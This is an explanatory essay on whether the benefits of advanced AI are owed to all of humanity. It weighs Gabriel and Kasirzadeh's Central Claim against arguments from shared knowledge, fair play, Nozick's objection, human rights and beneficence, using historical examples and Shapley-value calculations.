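# Do the gains from advanced AI belong to all of humanity?

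## What does it mean to say that AI's gains belong to humanity?

People who say that the gains from advanced AI belong to all of humanity hold that everyone, including those who had no part in building AI systems, has a moral claim on the good those systems do. Philosophers, United Nations officials and AI companies have endorsed versions of this view, often using similar words to mean different things. The view matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them at very high cost, and the models now write software, prove theorems and carry out parts of scientific research.

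*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives a long philosophical defence of the position. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies the argument concerns. The paper begins with two older inventions.

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed the obstetric forceps, which grip a baby's head to help delivery in a difficult labour. The alternatives included caesarean section, which was often fatal. For more than three generations the family kept the forceps secret to protect its business, hiding them in medical bags and under surgical drapes. Phillips, in *Men-Midwives of the past*, recounts that Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 to sell the secret, attempted to deliver the baby of a patient of the obstetrician François Mauriceau, and fatally ruptured her uterus. He seems to have found a Dutch buyer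 in 1692, according to the Science Museum Group. The wider profession learned of the design only after 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device he had invented independently. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that forceps became standard practice within a decade. The Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps* describes a slower spread, with the instrument common knowledge by the 1730s but not yet in extensive use.

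The second invention is the three-point seat belt. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at the Swedish car maker Volvo, designed a belt that holds the chest and hips and that a driver can fasten with one hand. Volvo applied for a patent in 1958, put the belt into its cars in 1959, and let every other manufacturer use the design without paying royalties. Volvo says it opened the patent "immediately", while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* seems to place the decision around 1963. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the design has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

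Opening the seat belt patent did not by itself get people to wear belts. According to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history by the German patent office (DPMA), Germany required belts in new cars from 1974 and required people to wear them from 1976, yet only about 60 percent did. The rate passed 90 percent after August 1984, when the state began to fine people 40 marks for driving without one.

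### The Central Claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend what they call the Central Claim, that advanced technologies belong to the world in the sense that "everyone has a ..." They offer five arguments for it, which appeal to human rights, beneficence, the luck of where a person is born, the shared stock of human knowledge, and the injustice of the world economy.

The claim covers literally everyone, including fishers, farmers, young children and the inhabitants of remote islands. It applies whether or not they contributed to the technology or live in the inventor's country.

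A material benefit consists of goods, services or money that a person receives, not just the opportunity to obtain them. About two billion people have no Internet access, so a free chatbot gives them nothing until somebody provides a connection. The benefit can also be indirect. A patient benefits when a clinic uses a model to read their X-rays, and a household benefits if it receives part of the money that the technology earns.

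To count, a technology must be transformational, meaning that it profoundly affects many aspects of life, and beneficial, meaning that people can expect enormous value from it if they distribute and use it well. The clearest candidates are general purpose technologies such as electricity, which have uses across the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect advanced AI to meet both conditions, but accept that the Central Claim may not apply if it doesn't. Their opening examples, forceps and seat belts, are doubtful candidates because each did only one job, though they saved a great many lives. These cases show how much depends on an inventor's decision to share, but not whether the same duty to share holds for a technology that costs billions of dollars to build.

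The case for the claim is also *pro tanto*, meaning that it has real moral weight but can be outweighed by stronger considerations, such as safety. Where knowledge could do serious harm as well as good, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow its holders to restrict it and deliver the benefit in some other way, for instance through a service that does not expose the dangerous details. The claim also does not require equal shares. Inventors and investors may be owed more than other people, but if the claim is right, they may not keep all of the benefit.

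The Central Claim leaves much undecided. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say only that each person is owed "something significant", and that the amount depends on such things as how badly off people are, how large the gains turn out to be, who contributed what, and whether governments are doing their part. They describe the claim as "mechanism agnostic", meaning that free release, subsidised access, public services, redistribution of profits and even ordinary sale at prices people can afford could all satisfy it. The duty-bearer (the person, company or state that must act for someone else's claim to be met) varies from one of their arguments to another. They treat who should govern the technology as a separate question. They think it likely that people have a right to a say, but they do not include that right in the Central Claim.

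The claim's openness makes it easy to accept but hard to apply. An economist who expects competition to make AI cheap everywhere and a campaigner who wants the public to own the AI companies could both agree with it, though they would disagree about facts and institutions. Neither could defend an arrangement under which some people predictably receive nothing, since Gabriel and Kasirzadeh regard any arrangement that ignores the claim as presumptively unjust.

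### What can "belong", and in what sense

In ordinary English a thing that belongs to someone is that person's property. The Central Claim uses the word in a weaker sense, and public debate about AI uses it in at least four:

- **A claim to benefit** is a moral entitlement to receive some of the good that a thing does.
- **Legal ownership** is a right, enforceable in court, to use or sell a thing and to exclude others from it.
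- **Control** is the power to decide who may use a thing and on what terms.
- **Credit** is recognition as its source.

Ownership, credit, benefit and control were separate in the case of the seat belt. Volvo owned the patent, Bohlin has the credit, and drivers of every make of car benefit. When Volvo waived royalties, it gave up most of its control over who could make the belt but still owned the patent. The Chamberlens' control, by contrast, depended on secrecy and ended once Palfijn published.

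Speakers often switch between these senses without saying so. At a summit in India in February 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that "AI must belong to everyone", as UN India reports. He was introducing a scientific panel of 40 experts from different regions, so "belong" there referred to representation, which is closest to control. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, a statement of plans by two leaders of the AI company OpenAI, write that "this transformation should belong to everyone". Just before this, they object to a future in which a few institutions hold most of the capability and most of the profit, so their use of "belong" covers both control and benefit. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found a similar ambiguity in an earlier slogan, "the democratisation of AI". They found that people who called for it variously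 meant wider use, wider participation in development, a wider spread of profits or shared governance, and that these goals sometimes conflict.

"Gains" is also ambiguous. It can refer to discoveries, capabilities or income, and sharing works differently for each.

A discovery, such as a theorem or the structure of a useful molecule, is a non-rival good, which means one person can use it without leaving less for others. Sharing it may still reduce the sales of those who already have it. A non-rival good also isn't always freely available. The Chamberlen family hid the design of the obstetric forceps for a century, and a patent can keep others from using an idea that everybody can read.

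A capability is what a model can do, as distinct from any particular result it has produced. It resides in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a developer that publishes the weights hands over the capability itself and cannot easily take it back. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and calls the worry misplaced in retrospect. Weights resemble a discovery in that anyone can copy them at almost no cost. But running the model takes chips and electricity, and the chip time and electricity used to answer one person's question cannot be used to answer another's.

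Income is simply money, and it is fully rival. A dollar that goes to a shareholder does not go to anybody else.

An imaginary case shows how the answers vary. Suppose a university laboratory pays for access to a company's frontier model, and the model finds a molecule that cures a disease. The laboratory patents the molecule and licenses it exclusively to a drug maker.

| | Who benefits? | Who owns it? | Who has control? | Who has the credit? |
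|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discovery** (the molecule) | Patients who can get the drug | The laboratory, through its patent | The drug maker, which decides supply and price | The laboratory's researchers, and perhaps the model's developer |
| **Capability** (the model) | Customers with access, and those they serve | The developer | The developer, which sets the terms of use | The developer's engineers, and those whose research they built on |
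| **Income** (drug sales and model fees) | Shareholders, staff and the treasuries that tax them | The companies that earn it | Company boards and, through taxation, governments | The managers and investors who brought the products to market |

Changing one cell need not change the others. A government could buy the drug for every patient in the country without changing who owns the patent. The developer could publish the model's weights, which would let other laboratories search for other drugs but would not help a patient who cannot afford this one. A tax on both companies could pay for a cash grant to every household without changing the price of the drug or the terms of access to the model.

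The Central Claim concerns only who benefits, not what kind of gain they receive. A person might receive the cure, better care from a clinic that uses the model, or a share of the profits. Arguments for public ownership of AI companies, or for a public vote on what they build, therefore need further premises.

### The wording of the promises

AI developers were promising universal benefit a decade before Gabriel and Kasirzadeh wrote. OpenAI (2015) said it would be a nonprofit that advanced AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money. It also promised to share any patents with the world, much as Volvo had done. Four days later, MIT Technology Review (2015) quoted the philosopher Patrick Lin, who asked "who gets to define what the good outcome is?"

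The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles that researchers and others drew up at a conference at Asilomar, in California. Three of them concern who should gain from AI. The Shared Benefit principle says that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible". Under Shared Prosperity, the wealth that AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Under Common Good, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should serve all of humanity "rather than one state or organization".

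These sentences drew wide agreement partly because they leave so much undecided. Berendt (2018) points out in *AI for the Common Good?!* that the three do not name the same group. "As many people as possible" means little until someone specifies what is possible, and "shared broadly" fits very different distributions. The principles also provide no way to decide between conflicting ideas of what is good.

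Commentators who endorsed the principles read them differently. In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, Conn (2018) interviewed the psychologist Joshua Greene, who took Shared Benefit as a message to whoever first obtains advanced AI: "It's not yours." That comes close to denying private ownership. Lin worried in the same article that a principle about benefiting as many people as possible could excuse serious harm to a small group. The Central Claim is less exposed to this objection, because each person holds the claim and a gain to somebody else does not satisfy it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality* (Conn, 2017), Guruduth Banavar of IBM said he would rewrite Shared Prosperity so that prosperity was "available as an opportunity to the broadest population". His revision would promise people only a chance to benefit, which they could have without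 benefiting, like the German drivers who left their belts unfastened.

OpenAI's current mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also states there that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must act in another's interest, as a trustee does.

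OpenAI's tax filings once set a more definite standard. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared them year by year. From 2016 to 2023, each filing included the aim that AI's benefits be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The filing for 2024, the year before OpenAI finished restructuring as a more conventional for-profit business, dropped the phrase. OpenAI said it had changed the words to serve the same goal. But "evenly" had been the only word in the mission about how large one person's share should be compared with another's.

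On its own, the phrase "benefits all of humanity" has at least three readings. It could mean that humanity's total gain is positive, which would be true even if a billion people received nothing. It could mean that each person gains something, even if only a dollar. Or it could mean that each person gains a substantial amount, which is roughly what the Central Claim requires. Neither the phrase nor the Central Claim specifies how to count people who also lose something. For example, a translator who loses her livelihood to AI and gains a free assistant has received a benefit, yet she may be worse off than before.

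OpenAI has given more detail in its more recent statements but has not chosen among these readings. Altman and Pachocki want to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", which is a promise about capability. They are more cautious about income, saying that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity that AI creates. This is Banavar's formula again, and it falls short of what the Central Claim requires.

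Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, rejected the suit because he had filed it too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise (Fortune, 2026).

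## Does everyone have a claim because AI is built on shared knowledge?

A promise of universal benefit binds, at most, the company that made it, but the fourth of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments would apply to every AI developer because it starts from how AI came to exist. They describe a "global tree of knowledge", the ideas, data, theories and methods that people have built up over thousands of years. Large language models, the AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, depend on this knowledge. For example, the binary logic inside their hardware goes back to Leibniz and Boole, mathematicians of the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. No company could have worked everything out for itself. They conclude that developers owe something back, and argue for this in two ways.

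One argument is that science depends on inherited knowledge, which people have used and added to for many generations. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh appeal to communalism, a norm described by the sociologist Robert Merton, under which those who draw on shared knowledge should also contribute to it. At a minimum, developers should share ideas that could help humanity, except those too dangerous to publish. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think a developer makes a fuller return if it also funds the education, health and well-being of the people who will carry science on. They mention research on "lost Einsteins", people who would have produced important inventions but grew up without the means to become inventors.

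The other argument is based on what people contribute now. A frontier model requires educated workers, universities, data that people have put online, power grids, transport, mines, a world trading system and the taxes that pay for much of this. Almost everyone contributes to this, directly or indirectly, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back. They quote the philosopher John Broome's view that even "weaker claims require some satisfaction". By this reasoning, a miner of rare earths may be owed less than a chip designer but is still owed something.

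These arguments imply debts to different people. Most of the people who built the inherited stock of knowledge are dead, so someone else would have to receive their payment. Present contributors can receive payment themselves, but only for what they contributed.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also add to Merton's norm when they move from sharing knowledge to sharing money. A company that published all its research but shared none of its money would comply with the norm as they state it. They extend the norm to reinvesting in the people who will sustain science, which is a better reason to fund schools than to send money to a retired farmer.

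### How large is the inheritance?

In a 2000 Boston Review forum on basic income, Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and Nobel laureate in economics, estimated how much of today's income comes from shared knowledge. He compared rich countries with poor ones. People in poor countries are not lazier, so he attributed the income gap mainly to "social capital", by which he meant mostly stored knowledge, including technology and the skills of organising and governing. He found it hard to believe that social capital produced less than about 90 percent of income in a country like the United States. On moral grounds, he wrote, one could argue for a flat income tax of 90 percent to return the wealth to "its real owners".

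Simon then worked out a milder version, a flat tax of 70 percent. About half of the revenue would pay for all government programmes in the United States, and the rest would give each inhabitant about $8,000 a year. Earners would keep 30 percent of their income, which by his "rough guess" was three times what they had earned by their own efforts.

The political economist Gar Alperovitz and his co-author Lew Daly made a similar case in their book *Unjust Deserts* (2008). *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an excerpt from the book, notes that output per hour of work had risen about fifteenfold since 1870, though people were no more intelligent and worked no harder. It cites the economist Robert Solow, who calculated in 1957 that technical change, broadly defined, accounted for nearly 90 percent of productivity growth between 1909 and 1949. It also cites the economist William Baumol,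 who estimated that innovations since 1870 contributed nearly 90 percent of current GDP. Alperovitz and Daly call the knowledge behind this growth an "unearned gift of the past".

The three figures look alike but measure different things. Simon's is a guess about the level of income. Solow's is the growth left over after accounting for capital and labour, so it includes what inventors added during those forty years as well as what they inherited. Baumol's also combines old inventions with recent ones. Solow and Baumol give strong evidence that knowledge is the main source of modern wealth, but their figures don't show how much of that knowledge today's innovators inherited.

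Simon also proposed paying only the inhabitants of one country. He set aside the question of justice between countries, though he remarked that exporting knowledge was a relatively cheap way to help poorer ones. His evidence could count against a worldwide claim. If Americans are rich because of social capital that people elsewhere lack, and that capital belongs jointly to the members of the society that has it, then most of humanity has no share in it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh avoid this difficulty by starting from a stock of knowledge that the whole world has contributed to.

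A more basic problem is that such estimates work by subtraction. In *Unjust Deserts*, an interview with Daly and Alperovitz about their book, Lardner asked whether the few people who innovate have a special claim on the rewards. Daly replied that none of them is essential. Without Bill Gates the world would still have had personal computing, he said, but without the inherited knowledge "we'd still be counting on our fingers". Alperovitz gave the example of the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the same day in 1876.

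But if every living inventor and worker disappeared, all of today's income would disappear too. Subtraction therefore assigns 90 percent of the credit to knowledge and 100 percent to living people. Those shares add up to 190 percent, so subtraction can't be used to divide credit.

### A worked example

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a standard way of doing this. It gives each party its average marginal contribution, which is the value the party adds when it joins a project, averaged over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time.

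Suppose that shared knowledge and at least one AI lab together produce a technology worth 1. Knowledge without a lab produces nothing, and so do labs without knowledge. The labs are interchangeable, so a second one adds nothing. With two labs, A and B, there are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Whose arrival adds the value |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, A, B | A |
| Knowledge, B, A | B |
| A, knowledge, B | Knowledge |
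| B, knowledge, A | Knowledge |
| A, B, knowledge | Knowledge |
| B, A, knowledge | Knowledge |

Knowledge adds the value in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. Each lab adds it in one order, so each lab's share is 1/6.

The same reasoning works for any number of labs, m. Knowledge adds the value unless it arrives first, which happens in one out of every m + 1 orders, so its share is m/(m + 1). A given lab adds the value only if knowledge arrives first and that lab arrives second. The probability of this is 1/(m + 1) times 1/m, which makes the lab's share 1/(m(m + 1)). With nine labs, knowledge would receive 90 percent, the same as Simon's estimate, and each lab just over 1 percent.

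The match with Simon is a coincidence, and the shares depend heavily on who counts as a party. No lab could operate without breathable air. If we add air to the two-lab example as another indispensable party, air and knowledge receive 5/12 each, and each lab's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12. Nobody thinks the labs owe the air anything, so being necessary for a result is not enough to deserve a share of it.

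Whether the labs are interchangeable also depends on timing. Palfijn invented his forceps without the Chamberlens' help, so in one sense he could have replaced them. But he published about a century after they began using theirs, and an invention that arrives a century earlier is worth far more to the people who live during that century.

The calculation also treats knowledge as a partner who could have refused to take part. A landowner with the only well in a village can demand payment because he can refuse to supply water, but nobody can withhold calculus, because it is a non-rival good and its inventors published it long ago. The inventors are also dead, so the formula assigns 2/3 of the value to a party that cannot collect it.

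In a review of Alperovitz and Daly's *Unjust Deserts*, Watson (2009) objects that if past society is responsible for present profits, then past society is entitled to them, and living people are not. Daly answers, in the interview with Lardner, that no individual created the inheritance, so nobody deserves to benefit from it more than anyone else. That is a reasonable view of the knowledge itself. But everyone, including the labs, may already use calculus, and an equal right to use it does not obviously give people an equal right to what others make with it. Arguing for an equal right to those products requires a principle of equality as well as a fact about where knowledge comes from.

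### Is training data a special case?

AI developers use shared knowledge more directly than earlier inventors did. Bohlin used physics he had learned to design his seat belt. Language model developers collect the writing itself on an industrial scale and train their models on it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give this as a reason why developers owe more than someone who just happens to live in a world with science. Many of the writers, unlike Boole, are also still alive and could be paid.

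Under the Shapley value, the writers' share would depend on what fraction of them the developer needs. Suppose a single developer needs text from any q writers out of a total of n. The developer adds the value if at least q writers have arrived before it, which is the case in n + 1 − q of its n + 1 possible positions in the order of arrival. The writers together receive the rest, q/(n + 1) of the value. They therefore receive about half of the value if the developer needs half of them, and about 1 percent if it needs only one in a hundred. In both cases each writer's share is tiny when n is in the millions, because the developer could almost always replace one writer with another.

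Training data therefore makes the debt more definite, but developers owe it to fewer people. People who have written a great deal online have the clearest claim. People without Internet access have contributed much less text, and many have probably contributed none. They would have to base their claim on some other contribution or on the shared inheritance of knowledge.

### Nozick's objection

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people can owe anything for benefits they never asked for. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued against the fair play principle, which holds that those who benefit from a cooperative practice owe it a fair contribution. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had formulated the principle in 1955, and John Rawls developed it in 1964, mainly to explain why citizens should obey the law.

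In *The Principle of Fair Play*, Simmons (1979) quotes Nozick's example of a neighbourhood public address system. Some people find the system and decide to use it to entertain their neighbours. They assign each of the 365 adults one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed it, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up your day, since you may never have thought the entertainment worth a day of your time, and nobody asked whether you agreed to the scheme.

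Nozick then applied the point to culture as a whole, in a passage reproduced in the Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society*. People today benefit from language, institutions and ways of doing things that long-forgotten people created. According to Nozick, this does not create "a general floating debt" that today's society may collect and spend as it likes. If a group may not charge for benefits that it supplied without agreement, it certainly may not charge for benefits that others supplied. This is a harder objection to the argument from inherited knowledge than the public address system example, because the people who would collect the debt today did not supply most of the knowledge.

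Simmons replies to the first part of the objection by distinguishing accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. A person accepts a benefit only if they try to get it or take it willingly and knowingly. The neighbour with the open window has merely received one. Simmons contrasts him with Jones, whose neighbours dig a well after the local water turns yellow. Jones votes against the well and refuses to pay for it, but every night he takes water from it that nobody will miss. Simmons thinks Jones plainly has a duty to do his part, even though he never consented to the scheme.

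An AI developer looks more like Jones than like the man at the window, because it pays engineers to collect the world's research and build a product from it, rather than absorbing that research in the course of ordinary business. Jones owes something even though nobody misses the water, so a developer cannot show that it owes nothing just by pointing out that knowledge is non-rival. This is why Gabriel and Kasirzadeh stress active use, and on that point their answer to Nozick is convincing.

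Jones's neighbours dug the well for those who shared the cost, whereas researchers who publish a paper usually want strangers to use it. Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, says that if you could have negotiated a price beforehand but handed over the benefit without doing so, you have made a gift. He therefore limits the fair play principle to goods from which it is difficult to exclude anyone, where negotiating beforehand is generally not feasible. Published science fits that description fairly well, since nobody could bargain on behalf of everyone who has contributed to it. A newspaper archive doesn't fit if its owner sells licences, so a developer that copies it without permission may well owe the owner the price of a licence, but it owes humanity nothing for the copying.

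Arneson adds that a duty to pay arises only if paying would do somebody some good. Free riders act unfairly because they leave others to carry more of the burden. An AI company can't reduce the burden of Boole's work by paying now, because others bore it long ago. But universities, public archives and research agencies need money every year, and if a company relies on them without contributing, other people have to pay more or their work suffers. Fair play therefore gives developers a much clearer duty to help maintain these institutions than to pay for past discoveries.

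The principle also limits who can demand something in return. In Hart's version, the obligation is owed to the cooperating members of the scheme. Members of a scientific community can reasonably expect a developer to publish, review papers, train students and help fund research. A person who has no part in science is not a member of that scheme, so the principle does not explain why they could demand a share of the profits.

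Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, answers Nozick differently. He points out that the goods in Nozick's examples, such as street entertainment, are worth little. When a scheme supplies something everyone needs for an acceptable life, such as physical security, people can owe a contribution even though they had no choice about receiving it. AI developers certainly benefit from security and the rule of law, but so does everyone else in the same country, and governments already collect taxes to pay for them. Klosko's argument therefore gives AI developers no special debt beyond the one everyone owes.

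Even if developers owe something, they might claim the right to decide how to repay it, for example with a free chatbot. Some philosophers think that a beneficiary has this freedom. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, discusses their example of John, a runner who refuses to help his neighbours clean the walkways but bakes cakes for them every week. This seems fair enough. Klosko counters with Dolores, who dislikes driving and repays the parents in her carpool by writing a poem in their honour. He notes that people tend to overrate their own contributions, and that in a large scheme they will disagree about what counts as a proportionate return. He concludes that in large schemes supplying important public goods, participants should settle such disagreements democratically and then follow the rules. But the contributors to shared knowledge are spread all over the world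 and have no common body that could make such rules.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also observe that Nozick argued only against debts that others may enforce. A developer could have a moral responsibility to give something back even if it would be wrong to force it to. Arneson thinks that every moral obligation may in principle be enforced if the penalty is proportionate. Their disagreement matters in practice because a debt that nobody may enforce can justify appealing to a company's conscience but not taxing the company.

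### Have the contributors already been paid?

Developers already pay for many of the things they use, through salaries, taxes, and purchases of chips and electricity. In *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?*, Jankovic and Block (2022) make the same point against redistribution in general. The American senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, said that factory owners rely on roads and schools "the rest of us paid for", and Jankovic and Block reply that the rich paid for them too. According to a 2009 source they cite, the top 1 percent of American earners received 16 percent of earnings and paid 23 percent of federal taxes. They add that employees and customers use the same roads, so an extra charge on the rich is really a charge for using the roads more successfully.

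Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that developers give back in these ways but doubt that the benefits reach everyone fairly. They mention miners in distant countries, teachers, and workers who maintain basic infrastructure. Daly makes a similar point in the interview with Lardner, saying that taxpayers fund public institutions for "pennies on the dollar" compared with the value these institutions add to people's lives.

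A seller who receives much less than the buyer gains has not necessarily been underpaid. A carpenter may buy a hammer for $20 and earn a living with it for ten years, and the shop has no claim on those earnings. Showing that a teacher or miner is still owed something requires a standard for fair payment, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not provide.

Their doubt is more persuasive where no one was paid, or where the payment went to the wrong place. A writer whose work a company copied without asking has received nothing for it. An AI company's taxes go mostly to the governments of the countries where it operates, and may do little for a mining town on another continent. These grievances are real, but their natural remedies are licences, better wages and a fairer division of tax revenue between countries, none of which would give something to everyone.

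Jankovic and Block argue that even if a rich person does not deserve all of his income, it does not follow that anybody else deserves the rest. They suggest sarcastically that the authorities would have to make him burn it. But if nobody has earned a sum of money, people can still divide it by some other standard, such as need or equality, and almost any such standard is better than burning the money. Their objection does show that contribution alone cannot settle where the money should go.

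### Would the argument cover every invention?

Watson points out that everything people do builds on earlier work, including philosophy, religion and art. A bakery depends on arithmetic, the domestication of wheat and several thousand years of experience with yeast. If relying on shared knowledge creates a debt to all of humanity, bakers have that debt too.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh limit the Central Claim to transformational technologies, but the tree of knowledge argument doesn't require that limit. They could say that the debt grows with the benefit. The baker would then owe very little, and ordinary taxes would more than cover it, while the maker of a technology that changes the whole economy would owe a great deal. This reply is sensible, but it makes the debt depend on how much money someone has made, regardless of what they made it from.

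Alperovitz and Daly accept this consequence. One measure Alperovitz suggested to Lardner was an annual tax of 2 percent on the wealth of the richest 5 percent of American households, to pay for education grants. Under such a tax, the owners of an AI company would pay because they were rich, just as the owners of an oil company or a bakery chain would. The use of training data is the only reason to treat AI differently, and it favours the people who supplied the data.

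### People who contributed nothing

The Central Claim covers even two-year-olds. It is hard to see what a small child has contributed to a language model, and the Shapley value gives nothing to a party whose arrival never adds any value. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer two answers. The first, which is a separate argument, is that humanity may own the earth's natural resources in common. The second is that nobody can trace each person's contribution to the tree of knowledge, but contributions from around the world were clearly essential, so the best way to repay the contributors is to make sure the benefits reach everyone. For children, they suggest that the inheritance argument may support investment in the future of the knowledge system.

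The practical answer is somewhat persuasive. Suppose a shop discovers that it slightly overcharged thousands of customers and has no record of who they were. It could reasonably repay them by cutting its prices for a while. Some people who had never shopped there would gain too, but that is better than letting the shop keep the money. Likewise, an AI developer should not escape its debts just because it has too many creditors to list.

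But the new customers get the discount only because the shop cannot tell them apart from the old ones. They have no claim to it, and if the records turned up, the shop could repay the right people and charge everyone else the normal price. According to the Central Claim, each person does have a claim. Missing records can justify paying everyone, but they don't show that everyone is owed a payment.

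People's contributions can also be compared roughly even when they can't be measured exactly. Nobody can say what share of a model's value comes from a particular chemistry teacher in Nairobi, but she has almost certainly contributed more than a newborn baby. The difficulty of measurement also weakens Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's answer about payments already made, because it is hard to show that people's wages were too low if nobody can measure what they contributed.

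Another problem is the amount owed, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say is "something significant" for each person. If payment follows expected contribution, someone who has probably contributed almost nothing should expect to receive almost nothing. The tree of knowledge argument gives AI developers good reason to support the science they rely on, and gives a very large number of people some claim to a return. Any claim by people known to have contributed nothing would have to rest on their needs or on how unfairly the world has treated them.

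## Does everyone have a claim even if they contributed nothing?

Four of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments don't require a person to have contributed anything to AI, so they can apply even to a small child. They rest on human rights, beneficence (the duty to do good), the luck of where people are born, and the injustice of the world economy. A further argument is based on risk. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argue that everyone whom AI developers expose to danger should share in the gains if AI turns out well. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention this argument only in a list of ideas they did not pursue.

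### Human rights

Under Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, everyone has the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits" (quoted in Utrecht University's *Article 27*). The article's second paragraph protects the "moral and material interests" of people who produce scientific, literary or artistic works. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, Latin American delegates championed the right to science because they believed economic development required access to science.

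The Declaration was not a treaty, but states later put the right into one, the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966). Article 15 recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". It also protects authors' interests, which developers could cite in defence of their own profits. Article 2 requires each member state to work towards these rights "to the maximum of its available resources", both alone and through international assistance. The United States has not ratified the Covenant, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, although it is home to several of the leading AI companies.

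The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a group of experts, monitors the Covenant and publishes interpretations of it. In its *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020), "benefits" covers material products such as vaccines and fertilisers, scientific knowledge itself, and science's role in forming critical citizens. The committee also includes a right to take part in science and in decisions about its direction, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave out of the Central Claim. It wants states to share the benefits of science with the international community, especially with developing countries and people in poverty.

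Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a narrower moral argument, which starts from everyone's right to basic goods such as food, shelter, health care and education. Some technologies are necessary to provide these goods, or are the best feasible way to do so, and people who lack the goods have a claim on those technologies. In an epidemic, for example, the need for a drug can be urgent enough to override its maker's right to decide who gets it.

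Proponents of the human rights argument accept that AI is not yet necessary for most human rights, so their case depends on AI being an important way to fulfill them. They point to the spread of mobile phones in poor countries, which has helped people earn a living, get information and deal with emergencies. They also argue that technology can avoid some of the problems of foreign aid, which often comes with conditions, and of institutional reform, which can take decades.

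But a right to health care doesn't entitle anyone to a particular tool. If a nurse with a cheap test kit can diagnose a child's malaria as well as an AI model can, the child's right gives her family no claim on the model. How far the argument extends therefore depends on how AI compares with other ways of meeting the same need, which will differ between, say, reading X-rays and supplying clean water.

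The claim also ends once people's basic needs are met, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. That limit may rise, because what counts as a decent life depends partly on what technology makes possible. Nobody could have had a right to antibiotics in 1900. If AI makes expert medical advice cheap, access to it could become a basic entitlement too.

The Covenant sets a much higher limit, if it sets one at all, because it recognises rights to the "highest attainable standard" of health and to the "continuous improvement of living conditions". A claim that broad would cover far more people, but it is harder to defend as something every human being is owed. Even the UN Committee puts essentials first. Its list of core obligations includes access to the applications of science that are critical to health and other Covenant rights, but not to every useful invention.

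#### Who has to meet the claim?

The Covenant binds states, and the UN Committee holds that they must also regulate multinational companies under their control, including what those companies do abroad. In her report *Artificial intelligence and creativity*, the UN Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, Xanthaki (2025), calls on states to urgently set limits on corporations that use AI for profit.

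Companies have responsibilities of their own under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) explains that businesses must identify, prevent and reduce the risks they pose to human rights. These are mainly duties to avoid harm, so an AI company that violated nobody's rights could comply without giving anything away.

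Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore need a moral reason for developers to do more, and consider two views. On the institutional view, states have the first duty to protect their residents, but if a state fails, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help. On the interactional view, everyone, including companies, has a duty to help from the start but may choose how to carry it out.

Each view limits what people can demand of AI developers. If the duty to help falls on whoever is most able, it falls on rich governments and oil companies too, and it falls first on AI developers only if their technology can do something that other people's money cannot. If developers may choose whom to help, a particular farmer in Malawi cannot insist that they help her. She has a strong claim to enough food and medicine, but a much weaker claim that a particular AI company must provide them.

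### Beneficence

In its strictest form, the argument from beneficence relies on act consequentialism, the theory that everyone must always do whatever leads to the best overall results. Under this theory, if sharing a technology widely would do the most good, its developers must share it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note the usual objections that the theory demands too much of people, permits harming some to benefit others, and fails to respect rights.

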